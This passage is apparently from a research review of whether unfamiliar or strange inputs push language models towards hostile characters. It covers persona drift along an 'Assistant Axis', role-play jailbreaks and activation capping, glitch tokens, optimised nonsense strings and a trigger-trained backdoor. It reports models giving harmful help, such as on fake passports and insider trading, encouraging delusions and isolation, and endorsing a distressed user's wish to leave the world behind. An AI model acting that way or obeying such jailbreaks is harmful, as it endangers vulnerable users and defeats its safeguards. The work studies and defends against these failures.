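Most of these characters are dramatic, moody or unsuited to most jobs, but few are evil. Of the 12 different roles, only the ghost, the wraith and the leviathan are plainly menacing, and all three are Llama's. A trickster or an exile could be either menacing or harmless. The traits are somewhat darker, at least in Llama, where they include "petty" and "bitter". Gemma's include "whimsical" and "goofy", which are far from menacing. When the researchers instead ranked roles by how closely they resembled the model's ordinary self, the roles near the bottom in both Gemma and Llama included the fool, the zealot and the narcissist, who are tiresome but not villains in the usual sense.

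Some of the more sinister roles stand out along a different direction, Qwen's third component, which has caregivers, counsellors and healers at one end and hackers, spies, saboteurs and smugglers at the other. Lu and colleagues tentatively labelled it "empathetic" to "blunt". Since the components are at right angles, a model can in principle move a long way from the Assistant without moving towards the saboteurs at all.

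These results don't measure how often a model would play a dark character unprompted. The researchers and Claude chose the roles for variety, and the models played each one because they were prompted to. If the list had included 20 more kinds of demon, the average role at the far end would have been more demonic without any change in the models. The map therefore shows which characters the models can play, but it can't provide the baseline needed to test for a tilt towards dark ones.

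### Pushing a model away from the Assistant

Steering comes closer to such a test because it can weaken the Assistant without any text that describes a villain. Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles that resemble the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Without steering, the models usually played these roles while still saying they were AIs. The researchers then pushed the models' activity away from the Assistant at every token and asked questions such as "Who are you?" and "Where did you come from?"

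With a moderate push away from the Assistant, the models more often claimed to be someone else. Qwen tended to claim to be human. As an economist it said it was born in São Paulo, and as a debugger it called itself Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience. Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, and Llama took on human and nonhuman ones about equally. With a stronger push, all three could become theatrical and mystical. In the role of a judge, Gemma announced, "I am the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft". In the role of a planner, Llama described pausing to gaze into the whispers of the cosmos, then gave its name as Ka'zion.

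These speakers are grandiose, and some are faintly ominous, but the published examples are not hostile. Those examples are only a selection, however, and the scoring could not have revealed hostility, because the judge labelled each speaker only as the Assistant, a human, a nonhuman, a "weird" role or one of a few leftover categories. A lawyer who threatened the user would have counted as human. The prompts also named a respectable profession, which gave the model some idea of whom to play. A researcher could test whether the model tends towards hostile or dark characters by repeating the experiment without naming a role and scoring the replies for malice and despair.

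Lu and colleagues also steered two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, using the axis from their post-trained versions. They gave the models openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and had them write 400 continuations of each at every steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant produced more therapists and consultants, and more speakers who described themselves as kind or helpful. Speakers with a spiritual or religious purpose became much rarer. Anxious, impatient and stubborn speakers also became much rarer in Gemma.

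This suggests that post-training built the Assistant largely from helpful people in the pretraining text. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) takes the same view, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports it with evidence that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and still work after post-training. In base models, then, the clearest opposite of the Assistant seems to be a mystic or a preacher. But the labels for a speaker's purpose had no category for malice, so a self-declared assassin would probably have been labelled "other".

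In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) added random directions to the activity of Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model, as a control for their main experiments. They tested 50 directions at each of three layers, using the same 12 prompts each time. Between 20 and 36 of the 50 had a repeatable effect on the output, but most of those effects did not carry over from one kind of prompt to another. A few directions changed the tone of the writing, and their labels were "atmospheric", "grounded", "melancholic" and "soft".

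These random pushes produced nothing closer to hostility than melancholy, which counts against the idea that a model produces dark characters whenever something disrupts its normal working. This is only indirect evidence about unfamiliar text, because a strange prompt may disturb a model in ways that are far from random, and the researchers were not looking for hostility.

### Drift in ordinary conversation

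To study persona drift, Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns with the three target models, 100 for each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional support and the nature of AI. A typical user profile described a graduate student struggling with perfectionism who writes late at night when no therapist is available. The target models had no system prompt, and the researchers measured their position on the Assistant Axis at every turn.

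All three models stayed close to the Assistant in coding conversations and most writing conversations, although Gemma drifted in some where users wanted a particular creative voice. Conversations about emotional problems or about AI's own nature led all three away, whichever model played the user. Talking about AI had a stronger effect on Llama than talking about emotional problems.

The researchers also grouped the user messages that came before the highest and lowest scores. High scores followed requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits. Low scores followed confessions of vulnerability, requests for a distinctive voice, complaints that the model was hiding behind its training, and demands that it describe its experience, such as what the air tastes like "when the tokens run out".

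Unfamiliarity might explain the drift, since post-training probably includes far more coding help than talk about the taste of air, but nobody measured how common each kind of message was in the training data. The content of the messages could also explain it, because some of them are direct cues for another character. When a user asks a model about its inner life and calls its denials a performance, a speaker with an inner life is a reasonable prediction. A researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing very odd coding requests with very ordinary emotional ones. If unfamiliarity is the cause, the odd coding requests should produce more drift.

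The simulated users may also have made drift more likely, because they were told that the purpose of the role-play was "evoking interesting persona behavior" in the other model. People checked that the transcripts sounded natural, but conversations that sound natural can still be unrepresentative.

Danilov and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into many narrow features, and looked for features that are active when the model plays a role or writes a story but usually inactive when it speaks as the Assistant. One such feature was active in 4.3% of Gemma's ordinary replies, compared with 16.2% when the user expressed anger and 23% when the user expressed stress. In these cases, Gemma might add stage directions or speak in a theatrical voice. Playful messages also raised the figure, to about 6%, so the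 trigger is not always negative.

Danilov and colleagues then ran ten-turn conversations with 12 emotional openings and 12 neutral ones. In the emotional conversations, Gemma entered the theatrical state at once and stayed there. Llama 3.1 8B showed no sign of it on the first turn but reached the level typical of role-play by the fourth. Neither model entered the state in the neutral conversations. The experiment was small, and the two models behaved differently, so results from one model may not predict when another will move away from the Assistant.

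The drifted characters in Lu and colleagues' case studies were often dangerous, but affectionate. When one simulated user became convinced that they had awakened Qwen's mind, Qwen called them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". It told another, who was cutting off all human contact, "I will be with you forever". Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind and did not recognise the emergency. In all three cases the model acted as a devoted companion, so a search for hostile language would not have found the harm. These cases are good evidence that drift can be harmful, but they don't show drift towards a negative-valence character.

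### Coding sessions and newer models

Lu and colleagues' models are well behind the most capable ones today, and none of them used the step-by-step reasoning that is common in later models. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations, including newer ones. They took a real 1,242-turn session between a programmer and Claude and copied it up to each of 12 points. They gave each copy to every model and asked an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual Assistant.

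For comparison, the researchers gave the models filler text of the same length and layout, similar to the "lorem ipsum" that designers use as a placeholder. Seventeen of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. In a September 2026 extension, the gap was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5, almost zero for GPT-6, and somewhere in between for Claude Fable 5.1.

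This is compatible with the finding that coding keeps models near the Assistant, because the two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues measured internal activity while the model was helping with code, and Ding and colleagues measured how it talked about itself afterwards. A model that would normally say it has no preferences might then choose Python because "the feedback loop is instant". When asked directly what it was, it usually still gave the Assistant's answer, so this is a more relaxed Assistant rather than a different character, dark or otherwise.

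The size of the effect is also uncertain. When the researchers extended the work to 57 sessions, ratings from five judge models differed on whether the average gap was positive, but agreed on which models drifted more. The drift was present at the first checkpoint in each session and did not grow afterwards.

Long stretches of meaningless filler text moved the models less far from the Assistant than ordinary programming sessions did. Sessions with their contents shuffled, and sessions on unrelated work, moved them about as far as intact ones. If unfamiliarity or loss of meaning were enough to displace the Assistant, the filler should have moved them at least as far as the programming sessions did. But placeholder text is common on the web, so we can't conclude much from this about meaningless text that is also rare in pretraining.

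### Whether a conversation can come back

If the Waluigi argument is right, a model that has adopted a dark character should have difficulty leaving it. Lu and colleagues have some evidence on this. They converted about 15,000 user messages per target model into numerical summaries of their meaning, and used these to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the Assistant Axis. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R²), but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The researchers concluded that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on its previous position.

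If so, an ordinary request should be enough to bring the Assistant back. But these figures can't establish that, because people tend to stay on one subject, so each message carries information about earlier ones. Two invented models show the problem. The first has no memory, so its position depends only on the latest message and random noise. The second carries half of its previous position into each new turn. Suppose the effects of successive messages correlate at 0.5 for the first model and at 0.8 for the second. With suitable amounts of noise, messages explain 65% of position and 12% of movement in the first model, and 74% and 10% in the second. Both pairs are close to what Lu and colleagues found.

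A direct test would be to send the same plain request after different conversations and check whether the replies still differed. One of the case studies comes close. The first message told Qwen to play an information broker who deals in insider trading, and Qwen left the Assistant's range and gave unethical advice. The user then asked practical questions, including how a hobby investor should do research. After giving several explanations, Qwen had drifted back into the Assistant's range. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, whereas it had consistently complied before.

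That is evidence of partial recovery, since nobody told Qwen to drop the role. But Qwen still helped with the passport half the time while its score looked normal, so the score on the axis may return to its usual level before the behaviour does. The broker was a businesslike criminal, and a hostile or despairing character might be harder to leave, particularly if users respond to threats with the kind of emotional message that promotes drift.

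Ding and colleagues restored the usual style with a single exchange of about 78 tokens. However, the exchange included a statement to the model that it had no aesthetic preferences, and replies that disclaimed preferences scored better. Other insertions, such as a repeat of the original instructions, worked about as well. The result shows that models in this state still follow instructions, but it is little evidence of whether they would recover without any.

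### Distance from the Assistant and harmful answers

Moving away from the Assistant makes a model more likely to give harmful answers. Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to produce 2,750 openings. After each opening they asked 440 harmful questions, one at a time, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. They compared the model's position after each opening with how often it then gave harmful help.

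The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52 in size, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further out, the results depended on the role. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a plain-language account of the study, says that "some (though not all)" of the distant characters complied at substantial rates.

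Lu and colleagues interpret this to mean that once the model is no longer the Assistant, it may take on harmful traits but doesn't have to. We would expect this if the model lost the Assistant character without a tilt towards hostile or dark ones. But the experiment can't rule out a tilt, because the researchers assigned every role in advance. It also measured harmful compliance, not hostility.

Role-played characters may also keep some of the Assistant's better habits. Danilov and colleagues gave Gemma four roles: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of replies from all four, as it was for the Assistant. Characters in stories that the model wrote lacked almost all such features. All four roles were benign, and a hostile one, such as a demon, might have kept fewer of these habits.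 If the difference between role-play and stories holds more widely, a strange input that leads a model to write fiction could bring out darker characters than one that leads it to answer the user as someone else.

### Role-play jailbreaks and activation capping

In a role-play jailbreak, the user tells the model to be someone who would gladly answer a harmful question. Lu and colleagues took 1,100 combinations of role and question from a 2023 collection by Shah and colleagues that covers 44 kinds of harm. The roles include a cyberbully, a human trafficker and a sadist. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these prompts, compared with between 0.5% and 4.5% when they received the same kinds of question without a role.

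Some of the answers are as dark as anything in the Bing transcripts. Gemma, playing the sadist, described the fear in its victims' eyes as its symphony. But the prompt had asked for a sadist, much as the Copilot prompt had described a tyrant, so the answer isn't evidence that models tend towards dark characters unprompted. The high rates do show how easily a prompt can override post-training.

Steering the models towards the Assistant reduced the harmful answers, but constant steering can damage a model's other abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes the model's activity only when it moves too far from the Assistant:

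h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activity at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along that axis. The threshold τ is the lowest position allowed. If the threshold is 5 and the model is at 7, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the model is at 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds three units of v and moves the model up to 5. The formula changes only the model's position along the axis and leaves the rest of its activity as it was.

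The researchers set the threshold at the 25th percentile of positions across their recorded replies, about where the Assistant normally sits. They applied it at eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic more cautiously puts the cut at roughly 50%. The 60% figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers tried many settings and picked the best using the same kind of jailbreak prompts. Jailbreaks also succeeded so often here that a quarter or more would still work after a 60% cut.

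Capping also gives evidence about causes. It would pull a model playing an angel back towards the Assistant as readily as one playing a demon, so it doesn't target malice. If it prevents more than half of the harmful answers, then many of those answers depended on the model having moved away from the Assistant, whichever character it had become. This inference isn't certain, because the far end of the axis is an average that includes some villains, and "subversive" is one of its associated traits. A push towards the Assistant may therefore also be a small push away from malice.

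In the case studies, the capped models stopped encouraging delusions and suggested that isolated users contact other people. But capping did not always remove the assigned character. When Lu and colleagues replayed the insider-trading conversation with capping on, Qwen still played the broker but recommended legal alternatives or refused to help.

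## Rare tokens and random corruption

Most of the dark characters in the experiments so far appeared because a prompt had described them. A glitch token is a better test of unfamiliarity itself, because it seems to describe nobody and is about as unfamiliar as an input can be. The best-known example, " petertodd", led versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to write about tyrants, demons and the end of the world. Whether this is evidence of a general tendency towards dark characters depends on how models respond to other glitch tokens.

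### How a vocabulary comes to contain tokens the model hardly knows

Developers build a model's vocabulary of tokens before training, usually by byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single bytes, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, and merges it into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the planned size, so any string that is common enough in the sample gets its own token. During training, the model learns an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model.

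If a string was common in the sample but developers filtered out the pages where it appeared before training, its embedding hardly changes from its random starting point. GPT-3's vocabulary contained usernames from a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, and scraps of log files from computer games. One of the usernames was SolidGoldMagikarp, which ChatGPT treated as the word "distribute". Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) first described this kind of failure in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*.

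The merging process can also create such tokens by itself. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the token for "Infrastructure" is built from the intermediate token "rastructure", which almost never occurs alone. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten openly available models by asking them to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. The models failed at least one of these tasks on between 12% and 20% of the tokens. This definition of a glitch token is broad, since 15% to 29% of those tokens caused failures only in the counting task, but the results show that glitch tokens are not limited to a few oddities in old models.

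### What GPT-3 wrote about " petertodd"

Matthew Watkins and Jessica Rumbelow came across the token " petertodd" in January 2023. Apart from the space at the front, it matches the username of a Bitcoin developer. Watkins had been asking davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 with some training to follow instructions, to repeat one glitch token after another. Changes as small as swapping single quotation marks for double ones could completely change the reply. When Watkins added "immediately!" to the request, the model spelled out "Nothing is fair in this world of madness!" letter by letter in about half of the runs and repeated the letter N in the rest.

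Watkins (2023), in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, followed this up with many other prompts, typically running each 250 times. Asked which Bible character was most closely related to " petertodd", davinci-instruct-beta named Satan 75 times, and Judas, the Devil, Lucifer or the Antichrist another 59 times. For *The Lord of the Rings*, 187 of the 250 answers were Sauron, Gollum, the Balrog or Saruman. The pattern was weaker elsewhere. For *The Simpsons*, Mr Burns came first with 47 answers, but the kindly Ned Flanders tied for second with 28. Casually asking what the deal was with " petertodd" often produced answers that seemed to be about a tyrant, an antagonist or a nihilist.

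The same model's poems about the token were mostly bleak, on subjects such as rage, rotting bodies and nuclear war. A much smaller proportion were warm, including one that thanked somebody for a life raft. Others had no particular emotional tone or were about cryptocurrency. Watkins published 400 unselected poems, so readers can check this impression, but did not report how many were dark.

In most of these cases, a user had asked for a name or a poem and the model described a villain. This dark imagery doesn't show that the speaker was hostile. Some interviews with " petertodd" did produce a menacing speaker, but the prompts often encouraged this. One prompt introduced a "linguistic entity" that had surfaced inside a language model and gave it a few arrogant opening lines. Watkins concedes that the result was "not that surprising".

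Even so, the loss of the Assistant can't explain all of this. The base model davinci, which had no trained Assistant to lose, also wrote disturbing folktales about " petertodd", whose themes included devils, dictators and mutilation. With this one token, then, the output does seem to have tilted towards dark material.

### The opposite case of " Leilan"

A later version of GPT-3, text-davinci-003, had more training to be helpful and polite. When Watkins asked it 2,000 times for a poem about " petertodd", it usually changed the subject to another glitch token. " Leilan" appeared in 1,042 of the poems, " Pyrrha" in 488 and " Skydragon" in 485, and some poems named more than one. Only 12 poems, or 0.6%, mentioned " petertodd" (the post incorrectly gives 6%). Seven poems mentioned Ultron, a robot villain from Marvel comics.

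Leilan is a character in the Japanese mobile game *Puzzle & Dragons*. The poems usually portray her as a moon goddess who brings love, wisdom and hope. Earlier versions of the model also described her favourably, so the later model's politer training may not be the whole explanation. Watkins had each model complete the phrase "Leilan is the archetype of" 500 times. The base model used the word "goddess" in 43% of completions and referred to motherhood in 32% and war in 15%. For davinci-instruct-beta, the figures were 67%, 58% and 6%.

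The contrast was clearest in stories about an animal. In the base model's stories about " petertodd" and a duck, the Devil might appear or the duck might suffer eternal torture. With " Leilan", the story was more likely to be about a girl who nursed a wounded duck back to health. Both tokens were rare in training and the model was the same, so if rarity alone made output dark, the two kinds of story should have been about equally grim.

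### Controls and rival explanations

Watkins's data files include controls with randomly chosen tokens for some prompts, but the post gives no totals from them, so it doesn't show how often an arbitrary token would have led the model to name Satan. The post does report how often text-davinci-003 mentioned artificial intelligence for two other controls, the invented name "petertogg" and the glitch token " gmaxwell", which comes from the username of another Bitcoin developer.

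| Request | " petertodd" | "petertogg" | " gmaxwell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say something reassuring about it | about 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Cross it with language | about 35% | about 4% | 6% |
| Let it steer human civilisation | almost 60% | about 4% | about 4% |

On the last request, almost a quarter of the " petertodd" completions also mentioned Ultron, and none of the control completions did. References to AI don't measure how dark a completion is, so these controls can't settle whether " petertodd" darkened the tone. But another glitch token with a very similar origin did not have the same effect on references to AI, which suggests that something specific to " petertodd" was responsible.

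The tokens may have kept some meaning from training. Each probably appeared a few times in the training data, and those few passages could have had a large influence because there were so few of them. " petertodd" is a Bitcoin developer's username, which would tend to appear in online arguments, and GPT-3's completions about it do often mention cryptocurrency. For " Leilan", Watkins found fan fiction in which the character fights Satan, and an archaeological site in Syria called Tell Leilan, which texts about the goddess Ishtar might well mention. This would explain why " petertodd" was dark and " Leilan" was kind. But " gmaxwell" probably appeared in many of the same Bitcoin discussions as " petertodd", and the post doesn't report whether its poems were equally bleak.

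Another possible explanation is that a poorly trained embedding happens to lie close to the embeddings of other words or to a direction that carries a particular theme. Watkins (2024), in *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, tentatively suggests that " petertodd" lay near a direction for a shadowy trickster and " Leilan" near one for a mother goddess. Including either token in a prompt would then have an effect like steering. If so, a few glitch tokens should evoke dark themes, a few should evoke kind ones and most should evoke neither. Researchers could not check this directly in GPT-3 because OpenAI had not released its embeddings, and OpenAI withdrew the models in January 2024.

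The tone of the prompt also matters. Shortly before the models became unavailable, Watkins gave text-davinci-003 4,608 versions of a request to write about " petertodd", combining 96 phrasings with 48 types of text, and recorded which name the model was most likely to substitute for it. Requests for a beautiful psalm typically produced " Leilan", while requests for a warning to help with plans for world domination produced Ultron. Averaged over all the versions, " Skydragon" had a probability of about 0.22 and " Leilan" almost the same. Threatening phrasings could produce a villain, but villains were not the usual answer.

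Selection explains why this token became famous. Watkins had tried polite requests on several dozen suspicious tokens. The insistent wording that worked on " petertodd" produced nothing noteworthy with any of the others. But selection can't explain the hundreds of completions Watkins collected afterwards, many of them unselected. Leftover meaning and a chance position among the embeddings are better explanations for these completions, and either could also account for " Leilan".

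A few other tokens did produce hostile replies. When asked to repeat "StreamerBot", davinci-instruct-beta replied "You're a jerk". A token made of question marks and hyphens produced an obscene insult every time in early 2023. These replies are better evidence of a hostile speaker than the poems, because nobody had asked for anything dark. But they are a handful of cases among dozens of tokens. By the end of the year the model had changed for unknown reasons, and the question-mark token produced the insult in only about 3% of runs. The model repeated the token correctly in the rest.

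### Glitch tokens in larger samples

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers a broader sample of 7,895 glitch tokens across seven models, found by asking each model to repeat, spell and give the length of tokens. Three of the researchers then sorted the wrong answers into five classes. The table gives the results for four of the models on the repetition task.

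| Model | Random characters | Repeated the question | Misspelling | Unrelated answer | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 53.2% | 24.4% | 12.8% | 9.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 72.4% | 23.9% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29.7% | 27.5% | 27.3% | 15.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.4% | 27.8% | 10.5% | 14.3% | 0% |

Nonsense and plain mistakes dominate. No class covers hostility, but an insult would most naturally count as an unrelated answer, so the share of hostile replies on this task was probably no higher than the figures in that column. It may well have been far lower, because the unrelated answers Li and colleagues print are mostly harmless words such as "justice" and "Distribute".

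However, the setup may have hidden some hostility. Each prompt already contained the start of a cheerful reply, such as "Of course! Here is the repeated string", which left the model less room to switch to another character. When the researchers let models write at any length, replies to glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for normal ones. Li and colleagues also got the insult from the question-mark token, this time from text-davinci-003, and concluded that glitch tokens can cause toxic output. Their evidence supports that conclusion, but they don't report how often it happens.

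Glitch tokens seem to have a clearer effect on harmful compliance. Tang and colleagues put one glitch token into each of 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models. On average, the models gave unsafe replies to 23.4% of the requests. When the researchers replaced the glitch token with better-known tokens that spelled the same string, the figure fell to 6.1%. The text was identical in both conditions, which shows that the unfamiliar token itself made the models less safe. However, the judge assessed only the safety of the replies, not their tone.

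Maddula's encoded text instead lowered the rate of harmful answers, because the models could no longer understand the requests. A single glitch token leaves the rest of a request readable, so the model can still answer it, but with less of its usual caution. Unfamiliar input can therefore raise or lower the rate of harmful answers, depending largely on how much of the request the model can still understand.

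### DeepSeek's misreadings

The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 is a much more capable model than GPT-3, and R1 is a version of it that reasons step by step before it answers. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (2025) describes an automatic search through the 70,698 tokens that remained in V3's vocabulary after broken Chinese characters and other nonstandard text were removed. V3 received two requests to repeat each token, worded slightly differently.

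*Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* reports that the typical error was a misreading. V3 turned "CHANTABILITY" into "MERCHANTABILITY", which makes sense because the fragment normally occurs inside the longer word. It read "Nameeee" as an arrow, an emoji or a broken symbol, and when asked who "John Nameeee" was, it might describe John McCain or John the Baptist. Some tokens from languages of the Philippines produced unrelated words, and one produced an endless run of blank characters. R1 sometimes answered an arithmetic question that wasn't in the prompt, or mistook a token for the marker that ends its reasoning and stopped.

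The post reports no insults or threats from DeepSeek, although its tests used the same kind of request that had drawn insults from GPT-3. This is some evidence that glitch tokens don't generally bring out hostile characters. But the testing took only about a day and did not score the tone of replies, and GPT-3's darkest output was in poems and stories. A closer comparison would be to ask DeepSeek for several hundred poems about each glitch token in a random sample, and the same number about invented names.

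The post also reports that filling the conversation with the special tokens that normally mark its structure made DeepSeek lose its Assistant identity and continue text much as a base model would. Ordinary glitch tokens could do this too, and pasting in the whole post, with its many examples, did so consistently. The model then tended to repeat short sequences endlessly, and follow-up questions left it confused about what it was, but it showed no sign of a hostile or dark character.

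### Noise, repeated words and unfinished prompts

Random tokens can also appear in a model's own writing. A model chooses each token by a weighted draw, so it will occasionally pick a very improbable one. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) examines cases in which seemingly random tokens, including a Tibetan one, interrupted the reasoning of ZAYA1-8B, a small model. The text that followed mostly ignored the interruption. If a stray token were strong evidence of a corrupted or sinister speaker, we would expect the reasoning to change character afterwards. However, the report defines these episodes as brief and recoverable, which excludes any case in which the model never recovered.

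Endless repetition has a larger effect. In the experiment by Nasr and colleagues, a chatbot repeated one word until its output broke down. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure to attention, the process that sets how much weight a model gives each earlier token. Models normally give a lot of attention to the first token, which helps them write fluently. Long repetitions disrupt the circuit responsible for this, and the model starts to write unrelated text. Some sequences without repetition disrupt it in a similar way.

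The researchers fixed the problem with a targeted change to the model that did not harm its overall performance. This suggests that the model stops writing as the Assistant because part of its internal mechanism fails, not because a repeated word implies some other speaker. After such a failure, its output may be unrelated to the prompt, and there is no obvious reason why the failure should favour hostile text over the rest of what the model learned in pretraining.

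In July 2026, users found that a few ordinary characters could have a similar effect on Claude Opus 5. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) describes a case in which the user wrote only "see the below" and a dash. Claude wrote what might have come next in the user's message and, when asked about it, insisted that the user had supplied the text. Hruss attributes this to the model completing an unfinished prompt, as a base model would. Unfinished messages like this are common in pretraining data but probably rare in post-training.

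The text that replaced the normal reply depended on the user's wording. When the user promised a mathematical proof or a story below, Claude wrote one. Austin's Nerdy Things (2026), in *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”*, reports sending the model punctuation 649 times and, in one case, getting 5,000 tokens about a cartographer. According to *What Claude Saw Below*, the replies that Reddit users shared were funny, strange and often bewildering, and in some of them the model reflected on its own identity. We can't estimate the rate of dark replies from such hand-picked examples, but they fit the idea that the model writes a plausible continuation, which could be almost anything when the text gives so few clues.

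There is less evidence about noise in the user's message. Maddula tested spelling with digits in place of letters, as well as mixed alterations, but did not score the speaker's character. Ding and colleagues' placeholder text is too common on the web to count as random noise. None of the studies described here measured how often random characters, typos or scrambled words produce a hostile or despairing character rather than a neutral or nonsensical reply.

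### How much toxicity to expect without provocation

Any such study would also need a baseline rate of nasty replies to ordinary prompts. In 2020, the RealToxicityPrompts study by Gehman and colleagues showed that pretrained models could produce toxic text even from seemingly harmless prompts. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, give more recent figures for seven small models, most of them now several years old. They scored the output with Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier.

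The toxicity rate ranged from 2.6% to 21.7% on non-toxic prompts and from 63% to 99.5% on toxic ones, so a prompt's content made a very large difference. The paper describes this rate as an average toxicity score, but some of its figures for toxic prompts are higher than the average maximum score, which is impossible for an average. The rate is more likely the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic output.

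Toxicity is also a poor measure of character. On the non-toxic prompts, average scores for threats, insults and profanity were all below 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, though most models still registered some flirtation. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) likewise found that most models had low toxicity scores, but high ones in some extreme cases.

Random noise could make a post-trained model more toxic just by making it write more like its base model. On non-toxic prompts, Zhang and colleagues report toxic output rates of 20.3% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 2.6% for the version trained to follow instructions. If noise made the trained version write exactly as the base version does on clean text, toxic output would become about eight times as common without any tilt towards the negative. The rate under noise would have to rise well above 20.3% to show such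 a tilt.

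## Optimised nonsense strings: harmful text with or without a hostile speaker

Automated search can find nonsense strings that make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Some of the resulting text is as nasty as anything in the Bing transcripts. But whoever runs the search chooses the output in advance, so the text alone is weak evidence that nonsense pushes a model towards hostile characters.

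### Searches for harmful and harmless sentences

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) searched for nonsense prompts that would lead a model to write a particular sentence word for word. They took 200 target sentences from each of four sources: the openings of Wikipedia articles, news titles, the openings of company emails, and a collection of harmful text that included threats, profanity and discrimination. They tested two sizes each of Meta's LLaMA2-Chat and Vicuna, another open chat model. All four models are now more than three years old. The table shows how often the search succeeded.

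| Model | Harmful text | Wikipedia | News titles | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 55% | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 42% | 30% | 13% | 13% |
| Vicuna-7B | 81% | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna-13B | 77% | 71% | 44% | 35% |

Sentence length affected the search's success much more than whether the text was harmful. For sentences of up to ten tokens, the search succeeded 71% of the time in LLaMA2-7B and 91% in Vicuna-7B. For sentences longer than 22 tokens, the rates fell below 10% and 20% respectively. In LLaMA2-7B, the search also succeeded more often for harmful text than for Wikipedia text. That gap is about three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance.

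Predictable text was also easier to produce. On average, the models found the harmful sentences and the Wikipedia openings most predictable, and when the target was a random series of tokens, the search succeeded less than 3% of the time. Cherepanova and Zou did not match the four sources for length or predictability, so if the harmful sentences were shorter or more formulaic, that alone could explain the gap. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because predictability had no clear relationship with success for individual sentences, and the comparison between sources rests on only four averages.

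Cherepanova and Zou's figures imply that when they asked LLaMA2-7B in plain English to repeat a sentence, a typical token had a probability of about 8% if the sentence was harmful and 15% if it came from Wikipedia. After a nonsense prompt, the probabilities were about 62% and 55%. Harmful text was therefore less likely than Wikipedia text after a plain English request, but not after nonsense. They conclude that safety training may not carry over to such unfamiliar prompts. That would mean the Assistant's caution was lost, which can happen without any attraction towards hostile characters.

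The search measures how easily someone can force a model to write a given sentence. A tilt towards the negative concerns what the model writes when nobody has chosen the sentence, so even a gap that remained after matching would not measure it. We can also infer little about the speaker from a forced threat, as with a ransom note dictated to a hostage.

The text that the model writes after the forced sentence is more informative. In the harmless examples that Cherepanova and Zou print, the model usually wrote more text of the same kind. For example, after a title announcing the pet of the day, LLaMA2-7B added that today's pet was a very special one. We might therefore expect a forced threat to lead to more threats, but the threat alone could cause this, even without the nonsense prompt. To separate the two effects, a researcher could insert the same threat at the start of a reply to an ordinary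 prompt and compare the continuations.

### A fault in the model or a change of character

The persona selection model has difficulty explaining why these strings work, because nothing about them suggests a more compliant Assistant. Marks and colleagues suspect that the strings exploit faults in the language model. On their account, a fault makes the reply open compliantly, perhaps with "Sure", and the model then treats this opening as a sign that the Assistant is complying and continues accordingly. The model would therefore still be playing the Assistant when it gives a harmful answer, but the fault would make it do so badly.

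Alternatively, the string could change the character. If the model associates that kind of text with a compliant or hostile speaker, the string could serve as evidence of one. It could also push the model's activity towards another character without being evidence of anything, as Watkins suspected " petertodd" did.

A short trigger can switch on a hostile character if training has connected the two. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* describes training small chat models on 500 malicious replies to messages that began with a trigger, such as a rare word, and on 500 benign replies to the same messages without it. After training, the trigger sharply raised the models' scores for evil, which stayed near their usual level without it. Models are not trained to connect optimised strings with a hostile character, so this result shows only that the effect is possible.

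The two accounts predict different measurements:

| Measurement | Fault that spoils the Assistant | Change to a hostile character |
|---|---|---|
| Signal that precedes refusal | Falls | Falls |
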